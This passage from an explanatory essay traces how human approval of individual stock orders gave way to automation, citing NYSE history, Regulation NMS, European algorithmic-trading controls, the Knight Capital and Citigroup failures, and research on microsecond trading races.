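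| 1987 | Firms send whole baskets of shares to the NYSE by computer in a "split second" |
| 1992 | A large dealer in NYSE shares completes a typical trade in five seconds |
| 2000 | Orders from E*TRADE Canada's clients start going straight to the market |
| 2001 | American exchanges finish switching to prices in cents |
| 2005 | The typical opportunity in the Chicago–New York trade lasts 97 milliseconds |
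| 2006–07 | The NYSE makes automatic execution the default |
| 2008 | India lets brokers pass on institutions' orders without manual intervention |
| 2009 | The fastest route through an American broker takes 250 to 350 microseconds |

Traders were competing over milliseconds by about 2005. In its 2005 release adopting *Regulation NMS*, a set of rules for American share markets, the SEC discussed professional strategies that could depend on "millisecond differences" in how quickly a market responded. Lee estimates that traders were competing over microseconds by 2009.

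In Canada, approval ended several years before traders were competing over milliseconds. The American dates are less clear, because someone at the broker might still have read an order that arrived electronically. Different brokers probably stopped releasing orders one at a time at different points between the 1980s and about 2000. India made its exception in 2008, when the race was well under way elsewhere, so the dates there don't rule out speed as a cause.

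Speed did matter to some traders much earlier. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reports that after the stock market collapse, the NYSE asked its members to stop using SuperDot, its order-routing system, for arbitrage between shares and index futures, an early version of the Chicago–New York trade. Many firms had been using SuperDot to send their baskets quickly. A trader could still have approved each basket before a computer sent the hundreds of orders in it, but speed already gave these firms a reason not to have anyone read each order separately.

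### Small orders went first

Reading an order for 50 shares takes about as long as reading one for 50,000, so a firm trying to save on wages would automate its smallest orders first. A firm competing on speed would instead start with the orders that gain most from arriving early, mostly professional traders' orders in heavily traded shares.

Exchanges automated small orders first. The NYSE's 1966 program handled only odd lots, orders for fewer than 100 shares. The Pacific Coast exchange also started with odd lots, after a paperwork crisis had forced it to computerise its back offices, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. The NYSE's 1976 system accepted 100 shares at first. Nasdaq introduced electronic execution in 1984 with its small order execution system, according to the SEC Historical Society. When the NYSE began executing some orders automatically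 in 2000, it limited them to 1,099 shares.

Two other explanations for this pattern don't involve a race for speed. NYSE odd lots needed no judgement, because special dealers filled them at the price of the next trade plus or minus an eighth of a dollar. Keith and Grody also point out that the people whose work the NYSE wanted to automate were often wealthy, independent businesspeople, and some sat on its board. Starting with the orders they valued least would have avoided a fight.

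The number of orders was a problem long before trading programs were common. In 1961 the NYSE's ticker, which printed each trade, reached 900 characters a minute, about as fast as anyone could read, according to Keith and Grody. The exchange's next system had to abbreviate its messages on busy days.

Two former NYSE officials describe a similar limit forty years later. In *The Hybrid Market*, Pastina and Labovitz (2017) recall that the exchange counted the keystrokes its floor clerks made to execute orders and found more than 45 million a day. The average clerk typed two characters a second all day, and clerks for the most active shares typed seven or eight. The NYSE had permission for a new building, but its managers decided that a bigger floor would cost too much and that no clerk could type 20 characters a second. Pastina helped design the electronic system that the exchange chose instead,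 so he has some reason to present it as unavoidable. Still, he describes a limit on how many orders a clerk could process, which would have existed even if traders had not been racing each other.

In the 1960s, growth in the number of orders was an independent cause of the loss of human approval. By the 2000s, that growth was partly a result of the race for speed, as market makers kept cancelling and replacing their offers.

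Ordinary investors also wanted faster trades, for reasons unrelated to stale quotes. Electronic trading caught on at the Pacific Coast exchange partly because investors knew what price they would get, whereas a manual trade was about as likely to be worse than the quoted price as better. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE to Set Up an Electronic Trading System* reported that in 1999 many of the NYSE's member brokers were pressing it to copy electronic networks that were quick and cheap. The exchange's defenders replied that a broker who waits a few moments can sometimes get a better price. A client who would rather not wait 15 seconds still doesn't care whether her order arrives a microsecond before someone else's.

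### Prices in cents, and programs that split orders

American shares used to trade in eighths and sixteenths of a dollar. In 2000 the SEC ordered exchanges to switch to cents, and they finished in 2001. The change reduced dealers' profit on each trade and gave them more prices to keep up to date.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big Board Blues* reported that in 1992 Bernard Madoff's firm was handling 90 percent of its trades from computer to computer and typically earning a spread of 12.5 cents a share. (Madoff later went to prison for a fraud in another part of his business.) That spread is worth $12.50 on 100 shares. A one-cent spread is worth $1, which leaves much less to pay for a person's attention. Pricing in cents also divides each dollar into 100 steps, compared with 16 when pricing in sixteenths. If a share's value rises by three cents, a dealer quoting in sixteenths might leave its offer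 alone, but a dealer quoting in cents would usually have to change it.

Prices in cents came too late to have started the process. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, bring together figures for the share of NYSE volume traded by people on the floor:

| Period | Floor's share of volume |
|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70% |
| 1997 | 55% |
| 1999 | about 50% |
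| June 2006 | just over 20% |
| Mid-2007 | under 10% |

The floor had lost 20 points before the switch to cents, and it lost another 30 by June 2006. The steeper fall seems to have begun in 2002. Hendershott and Moulton connect the steeper fall with a service introduced that January, which let traders elsewhere see the NYSE's limit orders. The switch to cents had come only a year earlier, so it is hard to separate their effects. These figures also measure who traded, which is only a rough guide to who approved the trades.

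Programs that split large orders affected approval more directly. A pension fund that wanted 50,000 shares used to hire a floor broker, who bought a few at a time through the day to avoid pushing up the price. As trading became electronic, a program could do this more cheaply. If the program divides the purchase into 250 orders of 200 shares, a portfolio manager has approved the whole purchase, but nobody approves the individual orders.

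Speed can't have been the main reason for handing over this work, because the program is designed to take hours. But once the program leaves offers in the order book, they can go stale like a market maker's, so it needs to cancel them quickly.

### Regulation NMS and prices that needed a person

A trade-through occurs when one American exchange fills an order at a worse price than another is displaying. Under a 1978 agreement, exchanges were supposed to avoid trade-throughs in the shares they listed, whether the better price was on a computer or a trading floor.

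Suppose a floor-based exchange displays an offer to sell 500 shares at $20.01, while an electronic exchange has 500 on offer at $20.02. A buyer's order for 500 arrives at the electronic exchange. Under the old agreement:

1. The electronic exchange should not fill the order at $20.02, because a better price is available on the floor.
2. It sends the order to the floor, where a person has to respond. The SEC put the typical difference between automated and manual markets at one second against 15.
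3. While the buyer waits, someone else may take the shares at $20.02. If the floor's offer has also gone, the buyer misses both prices.

Under Regulation NMS, the electronic exchange can ignore the floor's $20.01 offer and sell at $20.02 at once. The buyer pays $5 more but doesn't have to wait. If a computer on the floor-based exchange would fill the order immediately, the electronic exchange would have to respect the $20.01 price.

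The SEC explained that an exchange's quotation counts as automated only if no person there can use discretion over an order once the exchange has received it. The exchange must immediately fill as much of the order as it can, cancel the rest if the sender asked for that, tell the sender what happened and update its displayed price. The 2005 release set no fixed time limit, but it let other markets bypass an exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. The regulations still require immediate and automatic responses, according to a copy on CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

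An exchange could still have a person answer each order, and investors could still choose to send orders there, but the exchange would lose trades to other markets even when it displayed the best price.

Both the trading firm Tower Research Capital and the Consumer Federation of America asked for a fixed time limit. Suggested limits ranged from one second down to 250 milliseconds. The SEC said it would side with long-term investors where their interests conflicted with those of short-term traders. It rejected the objection that forcing traders to respect better prices elsewhere would interfere with their millisecond strategies. Regulation NMS was therefore partly a response to the demand for speed, but mostly for speed measured in seconds.

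Regulation NMS also applies only after an order reaches the market. A broker could read every client's order before sending it and still comply. The rule explains why exchanges stopped having people answer orders, but not why brokers stopped reading them.

Faster execution may have made a broker's check more noticeable. A two-second check makes the client wait 20 percent longer if the order takes ten seconds to execute, but three times as long if the order takes one second.

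### What happened when the NYSE automated

The NYSE gave three reasons for its new Hybrid Market: customers wanted a choice between the floor's auction and faster electronic trading, volume was growing, and Regulation NMS protected only automated prices. Pastina and Labovitz call the regulation the "final blow". But the NYSE first applied for approval of the market in 2004, before the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, according to the file number on the SEC's approval order, *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006). The SEC had already proposed the regulation in February 2004, so the exchange may have been preparing for it.

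The NYSE moved its stocks to the new system in groups between October 2006 and January 2007, which gave Hendershott and Moulton something close to an experiment. They matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar price and company size, then compared the 20 days before each NYSE stock switched with the 20 days after. The Nasdaq stocks did not switch, so if trading changed in an NYSE stock but not in its Nasdaq match, the new system was probably responsible.

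| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to execute, largest fifth of companies | about 7 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| Time to execute, smallest fifth | 37 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Floor traders' share of volume | 15.3% | 11.2% |

These times cover market orders and limit orders that could trade at once. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), reports that the time for market orders alone fell from ten seconds to less than one.

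Trading also became more expensive. With the smallest fifth of companies excluded, the effective spread, which measures what traders actually pay, rose by 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the Nasdaq shares. This was almost a tenth of the earlier average. On the $10,010 purchase in the first section, the client would pay about 27 cents more. Over a full year, NYSE spreads fell, but by less than those of the matched shares.

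The 2011 paper attributes the wider spreads to adverse selection, meaning that people offering to trade lost more often to someone better informed. According to the earlier draft, floor traders dealt with each other every day, so they could refuse favours to anyone who took advantage of them. Before the switch, trades between floor traders moved prices less than purely electronic trades did, but afterwards they moved prices more. Hendershott and Moulton interpret this as a breakdown in cooperation, which might explain the adverse selection.

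The effect on price efficiency (how accurately prices reflect information) is less certain. The 2007 draft found no change, but the published paper found that prices became more efficient.

An earlier change at the NYSE had the opposite effect on spreads. Until 2003, specialists published their best prices by hand. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* reports that spreads narrowed for large companies when a computer took over. The difference may be that a person mostly adds delay when updating a price but adds some judgement when deciding whom to trade with. Floor traders' judgement was worth something to investors, then, and the NYSE gave up much of it to save several seconds. Those seconds mattered to customers and the SEC in 2006, but machines were racing over intervals thousands of times shorter.

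### Did people stay longer in slower markets?

If speed drove people out, they should have lasted longer where speed mattered less. Corporate bonds seem to fit this pattern. They mostly trade over the counter, where a customer asks a dealer for a price and the dealer decides whether to offer one. A conference at NYU Stern (2012) included "Click or Call?", a paper on over-the-counter trading by Hendershott and a co-author. A title is thin evidence, but this one suggests that telephoning a dealer was still a normal way to trade five years after the NYSE floor's share had fallen below 10 percent.

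Most bonds also trade rarely, so the cost of labour predicts the same result as speed. A rarely traded bond may also need someone who knows which investors might want it. Hendershott and Moulton argue that electronic trading isn't enough in every market, citing research on US Treasury bonds going "off the run", which happens when a newer issue replaces them as the most actively traded.

The NYSE's auctions are a better test, because they involve the same shares and the same specialists. After the exchange automated trading during the day, specialists continued to run the opening and closing auctions by hand. Arriving a microsecond early is worth much less in an auction, so this is some evidence that speed mattered separately from volume. But regulation may also explain the difference, because Regulation NMS makes an exception for single-price openings. And a specialist who sets one price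 for a whole batch of orders isn't approving each of them.

The comparison between large and small companies gives less support to the speed explanation. If speed was the cause, floor traders should have kept more of the business in small companies' shares, which traded more slowly. Yet just before the switch they had 16.7 percent of the volume in the largest companies' shares and 15.3 percent across the whole sample, probably because large investors' orders kept floor brokers busy in the largest companies' shares.

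London's trading floor disappeared much earlier. Pastina and Labovitz say it lasted only two weeks after the exchange went electronic in 1986. Its dealers kept trading by telephone from their offices, so people still agreed to trades, but the change showed that a trading floor could empty without competition over milliseconds.

### How much each cause explains

For clients' orders in shares, the evidence supports these grades:

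| Cause | Ending approval | Keeping it from returning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders and cost of labour | Strong | Strong |
| Regulation | Strong in Canada and India, weak in the US | Weak |
| Programs that split large orders | Moderate | Strong |
| Prices in cents | Weak, because they came late | Moderate |
| Clients' wish for a quicker trade | Moderate | Moderate |
| Race over milliseconds and microseconds | Weak | Strong only for clients in the race |

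The number of orders and the cost of labour get the same grade because the evidence doesn't distinguish their effects. A firm can handle more orders by hiring more people, until it decides that the extra staff cost too much. Regulation gets a strong grade in Canada because brokers had a legal duty to review orders until regulators released them from it. In India, the regulator's permission came first, but the brokers who wanted it may have been seeking speed.

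The wage bill is the main reason brokers don't bring back human approval of private investors' orders. The race for speed matters less, because a two-second check would cost an investor almost nothing on average.

The grades are different for firms that trade their own money. At these firms, the human step was a trader's decision to send each order, not a broker's approval, and it must have disappeared from the fastest trades before 2005. Speed is the most likely main cause, because arbitrageurs were already paying for it in 1987, although nobody has established when traders stopped sending each order by hand. Speed alone is also enough to keep people out, because a market maker that waited for a person to approve its cancellations would lose money even if its reviewers worked for free.

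## The decisions people still make

At firms whose programs send thousands of orders a minute, people still decide what each program may do and when to switch everything off. These decisions cover many orders at once. The only orders people consider individually are the few that an automatic check has blocked, and they decide whether to release each one.

| Decision | When someone makes it |
|---|---|
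| Approve a new or changed program | Before it trades |
| Set its limits | Before it trades, with later adjustments |
| Release a blocked order | After an automatic check has stopped it |
| Restart a halted program | After it has repeated itself too often |
| Use the kill switch | While something is going wrong |
| Review trades | From seconds to days afterwards |
| Certify that the controls work | Once a year |

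A kill switch stops a trading system and cancels its outstanding orders at once.

### What European rules leave to people

The EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out most of these decisions. The UK kept the standard when it left the EU.

A person designated by senior management must authorise a new program before it trades. A substantial update needs the same authorisation, and the firm must record who made each material change and who approved it. The firm must also set limits in advance on how many securities the program trades and how many markets it uses, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on the size of its positions.

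Article 15 requires the firm's computers to test each outgoing order's price, value and number of shares, and to cap the number of messages the firm sends. Both new orders and cancellations count toward the cap, so a firm that sets it too low could be unable to withdraw stale quotes.

Article 15(6) lets a firm send an order that its own computers have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk-management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is the closest the standard comes to per-order approval, and it is practical because it applies to so few orders. The firm has also lost any race to trade first by then, so a few more minutes make little difference.

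Under Article 15(3), the firm must count how many times a program has applied its strategy. After a preset number, the system must shut down automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. It makes sense to automate the stop and leave the restart to a person, because a faulty program left running can be very expensive, while waiting to restart a sound one usually means only some missed trades.

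Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The firm has to know which program, trader or client sent each order, so that it can withdraw one program's orders and leave the others. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the switch. The switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm may be left holding shares it never meant to buy. Cancelling many orders can also leave gaps in the order book, and the standard requires firms to plan how to shut down without disrupting the market.

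The Financial Conduct Authority's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), now in force in the UK, requires both the trader in charge of the program and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader to watch the trading as it happens. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The people who receive the alert must act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

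### How much goes out before someone acts

Five seconds is quick for a person but long for a program. A simple formula gives the scale of the danger:

loss = order rate × value per order × time to notice

The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 120,000 orders in the two minutes before anyone detects the problem. Each order is for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000. At 1,000 orders a second, the program sends $6 million of orders every second and $720 million in total.

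The formula gives the value of the orders, which is the most a firm buying shares could lose. Some of the orders won't trade, and the firm can resell what it has bought. If every order traded, a five percent loss on resale would be $36 million.

People also need time to stop the program, which can take longer than noticing the fault. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, describes a case at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2021. A software bug had switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the company's system began sending about 600 orders a second in one share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff asked the trading desk for permission to cancel and had stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the system had sent 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, more than half of them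 went out in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed.

With the SEC's invented program, the delay has these effects:

| Time until the orders stop | Orders sent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, the European deadline for an alert | 5,000 | $30 million |
| 65 seconds, if staff take a minute to respond to the alert | 65,000 | $390 million |
| 2 minutes | 120,000 | $720 million |
| 45 minutes | 2,700,000 | $16.2 billion |

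An automatic limit caps the orders a program can send, however long the firm's staff take to notice a problem. If the cap is $1 million, the program reaches it in a sixth of a second and can't send any more. A person still chooses the cap, and can spend a week deciding on it.

Per-order approval protects a firm differently, by reducing the order rate. If one person took two seconds to release each order, the faulty program could send only 60 orders in two minutes, worth $360,000 in total, even if the person approved every order without thinking. Some of the safety of the old arrangement may therefore have come from people's slowness rather than their judgement. Slowness doesn't protect a firm from a single enormous order, however.

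### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back several years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the router's servers.
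2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested Power Peg again afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for an NYSE service for private investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.
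4. On 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending small orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of them 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

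When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

The technical staff searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given them no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

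In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customers' orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

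A person approving every order would have limited the damage. At two seconds an order, one reviewer could have approved only 1,350 orders in 45 minutes, and Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares. The reviewer might also have questioned why the same order kept coming back. But an automatic check could have limited the damage without slowing the business down. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check could have stopped the router as soon as it sent more shares than a customer had ordered.

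Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but those checks could not catch a fault that came afterwards. The 212 original orders were fine, so a person who approved only those would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

### Reviews after the trade, and the yearly certificate

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a registered principal, a licensed supervisor at the broker, to review the firm's transactions and record the review in writing. The firm may concentrate on the trades that pose the most risk, so the principal doesn't have to study every trade in detail.

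The European standard requires automatic surveillance for market manipulation. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. Staff then compare suspicious trades with the firm's other trading. Someone reviewing trades afterwards can see patterns that a person approving orders one by one would miss. FINRA recommends that brokers combine the records of all the systems a client uses so that reviewers can look for possible manipulation across them.

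Reviews can also prevent the next accident if the firm draws a broad enough lesson from the last one. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its backup systems, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate real quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it never asked whether its controls would stop mistaken orders from other systems, and ten months later another system sent such orders.

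The Market Access Rule requires an American broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its regular review. This gives senior managers a personal reason to ask whether the controls work, but it does not by itself make anyone test them.

Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The SEC found it defective because it stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The wording was an accident, and correcting it would not have stopped the router. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for the chief executive, and all of them believed that Knight was complying. Staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the firm's controls, and in their reviews they had never considered what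 would happen if the router malfunctioned.

FINRA suggests that firms test their controls periodically and base the certificate on the results. The European standard requires each firm to check, as part of a yearly self-assessment, that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) examine it, and senior management must approve it. The UK updated the article on self-assessment in October 2025, mainly to replace references to EU law with references to British rules.

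### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Nobody at Knight had to approve the orders that did the damage. In May 2022, Citigroup's London trading company, which had sent a million mistaken orders the year before, required a trader to confirm a very large order before it could go out. The company's error on 2 May is therefore a useful test of whether requiring a person to confirm an order guarantees a real check.

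According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader checked the total, but the price feed for that field wasn't working, so the system substituted a price of minus one and displayed a value of minus 58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

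At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, and the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, which the trader could override. The soft block on the value of the whole basket should have produced the most useful warning, but it also depended on the missing prices, so its message, at the bottom of the list, was that the system couldn't calculate the value.

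The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final confirmation box then showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| Stage | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | $248 billion | Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion | The system rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets |
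| During trading | $163 billion | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders |
| Still available to trade | About $25 billion | The trader cancelled what was left |

The algorithm released the orders gradually to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over four percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it about £61.6 million in total.

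The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and a desk that usually handled outside clients' orders was covering for it. The algorithm sent that desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, but nobody there passed them on. Staff on the desk were calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team had a system that filtered out nearly all of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and didn't follow up for four hours.

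The trader more likely clicked through the warnings out of habit than because of the race for speed. The order was due to trade over many hours, so spending ten minutes on the warnings would have made little difference to Citigroup. Traders get used to clicking past warnings when most of them are false alarms. After a smaller mistake in November 2020, a trader had said that the warning box came up frequently because of problems with market data. Internal auditors had also found that year that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft limits.

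The case is a limited test of per-order approval because the trader was checking their own work and had a mistaken belief about what was in the basket. A colleague who saw only the figure of $196 billion would have had a better chance of stopping the order. The monitoring staff were independent, but they were watching orders already under way, and nobody had asked them to approve one. The error still shows that a firm can require a person to confirm an order, show that person the correct total, and get no real check.

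The trader was also the first to realise what had happened. At 09:07 another risk screen, which should have shown a bet on rising prices for about $1.1 billion of shares, instead showed an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing quickly. The trader realised the mistake from this plainly wrong figure, after 711 warnings had failed to reveal it.

Some of the fault lay in earlier human decisions about limits. Citigroup had automatically blocked oversized baskets on its New York desk since 2013, but had not given its London desk the same protection. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At the old setting, the control would have suspended more of the orders. On a different system,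 Citigroup's traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup set a hard block on baskets above $4 billion for the London desk and returned the price threshold to 5 percent. The new block would have stopped the whole $444 billion basket. It would still let through a basket nearly 70 times the size the trader intended, so catching a smaller error of the same kind might depend on other limits or on somebody reading the warnings.

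European regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the review as a response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, presumably the one involving Citigroup's mistaken orders, which traded in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The review led to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but it gives national regulators more detailed guidance on pre-trade controls, testing and governance.

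ESMA counts trading as algorithmic, even when people take part, if an algorithm determines any feature of an order beyond where to send it, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. On that reading, if a trader types in and confirms a basket by hand and an algorithm then splits it up and times it, the basket must still pass the automatic checks.

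## Is the spending on speed wasted?

Giving up human approval of each order might be a fair exchange if the extra speed made markets better for investors. Most economists accept that trading by computer did so. The last few microseconds are a separate matter, and the case against paying for them has four premises:

1. The news that sets off a race is public, so the winner has not discovered anything.
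2. If the winner had stayed out, another firm would have traded on the same news a moment later.
3. Nobody learns anything useful from a price that adjusts a few microseconds sooner.
4. The cables, chips and engineers cost real money and could have done something else.

If all four hold, the spending mostly decides which firm gets the profit. The profit itself is a transfer, because when a sniper makes $125 from a stale quote, the quote's owner loses $125. The waste is what firms spend competing for the $125, plus the value of any trades that investors give up because the spread is wider.

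### News that pays its owner and nobody else

The idea is older than electronic trading. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, assumed perfect and costless markets. He imagined a community that could pay an outsider to tell everyone at the same time which of several possible futures would happen, and concluded that the community should pay nothing.

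Suppose a trader learns a day early that hail has ruined much of the wheat crop. He buys wheat for $1,000 less than it will sell for tomorrow, so he gains $1,000 and the seller loses $1,000. The trade produces no more wheat. If finding out early took $300 worth of work, the trader is only $700 better off, and together he and the seller have lost $300.

The argument that this spending is wasted depends on nobody being able to do anything useful with the news. If a miller could order grain from abroad before a shortage began, a day's warning might be worth a lot, but no company can cancel a factory or move a shipment in ten microseconds. A wheat trader who learns of the shortage early also knows something that others don't, whereas the news in a race for stale quotes is public, and the fastest firm has it only a few microseconds before the others.

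A firm also has reason to spend more on speed than the speed is worth to everyone combined, which economists call over-investment. *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) describes a model by Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) in which some traders act on news before market makers can. The market makers lose money to them and may widen the spread for everyone. A firm deciding whether to buy a faster connection has no reason to count those losses. If the connection costs $40 an hour and wins $50 an hour from other traders, the firm gains $10 an hour by buying it, but traders as a group lose $40 an hour.

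### Finding the losers of a race

To test the second premise, a researcher needs to know who else was trying to trade, which ordinary market data don't show. If nine firms try to buy a stale offer, the order book records only the one that succeeded, because the other eight orders never trade or enter the book.

However, the exchange does send each of those eight firms a message that it failed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange, and Aquilina and colleagues used them for their study. The data included about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed British companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed every message, so the researchers could compare when rival firms' messages arrived to within a microsecond.

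They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one was trying to trade against a standing offer. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

The last condition is difficult to apply because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough. The study therefore counted two messages as simultaneous only if the second firm could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically takes about 150 microseconds to process an order and send out the result, and the fastest firms need at least another 29 microseconds to respond. A message that arrives 100 microseconds after the first must therefore be a response to some earlier news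 that both firms saw. One that arrives 200 microseconds after might be a response to the first firm's trade, so it doesn't count. The study capped the gap at 500 microseconds, even when the exchange was slow.

Very few of these races could be coincidences. Each share in the FTSE 100 received slightly more than one relevant message a second. If those messages had arrived at random, two would have landed on the same side of the book within 500 microseconds about four times a day, but the study found 537 races a day.

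### How much sooner the price adjusts

These races happened about once a minute in each share and took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. About 22 percent of the day's trading volume took place in that time.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, but a minority of much slower races raised the average lead to 79 microseconds. If every winner had stayed out, the first loser would usually have traded on the news or cancelled the stale quote instead, an average of 79 microseconds later. Over 537 races a day, this delay would have left each price out of date for roughly an extra 0.04 seconds. An investor trading at a random moment would have had about one chance in 700,000 of meeting an outdated price because of it. The second and third premises both seem to hold on these numbers, at least for the gap between one fast firm and the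 next.

In about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first didn't win, because small random delays at the exchange's gateways let a later message get ahead. Firms were therefore paying for leads so short that these delays sometimes erased them.

The first premise needs qualification. In about a fifth of the races, the winner had lost money one second later, so the news can't have been a perfectly reliable guide to the share's value. In about 14 percent of races, the best price on the relevant side had moved in the 100 microseconds before the race. Some of those races were probably responses to a large investor's order, as Kuhle argued, rather than to news from outside the market. But several firms still saw the same signal and raced to act on it, so the winner had discovered little that its rivals didn't know.

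### Who wins and who pays

The six firms that dominated the races traded in different ways. Four of them did 57 percent of the buying and selling against standing offers in races, but had posted only 11 percent of the offers that got taken. Firms outside the top six had posted 58 percent of those offers. A typical race in London was therefore closer to a few very fast firms trading against slower ones than to the contest between equals in the 2015 model. The study shows that the model also allows for this outcome.

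Each race was worth about £2 on average, or half the minimum step between prices. Together, the races were worth about £132,000 a day. That is 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value of trades outside races. At the second rate, the client who bought $10,010 of shares in the first section would pay 53 cents, and a pension fund that traded $10 billion of shares in a year would pay about $530,000.

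Aquilina and colleagues then estimate how much cheaper trading would be if nobody could profit from these races:

possible saving = cost of races per trade outside them ÷ effective spread outside races

The cost is 0.53 basis points and the effective spread is a little over 3, so the saving is about 17 percent. Chicago Booth reported a larger figure from the same research, one third of the effective spread, but it measures something different. Suppose that news makes a share worth 5 basis points more than the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The larger figure includes all 5. But the sniper pays the asking price, which is about 3 basis points above the midpoint, so its profit is only about 2, and the 17 percent includes only this profit.

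The 17 percent fall in spreads was calculated from the model, not observed. The calculation assumes that market makers compete hard enough to pass on everything they save, and that they can quote slightly better prices. The minimum price step might prevent them from doing so, although they could then offer more shares at the same price.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as "the same time":

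| Rule for counting a race | Share of trading volume | Cost (basis points of all trading) | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more participants within 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Two or more within 100 microseconds | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main rule | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two or more within 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two or more within 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

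The strictest rule misses races between firms with different equipment. The loosest probably counts some firms that were reacting to each other or to later news. Races cost investors money under every rule, but the possible saving could be less than half the headline figure or more than double it.

### From one exchange to $5 billion a year

The study's best-known number is that these races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. It comes from a short calculation:

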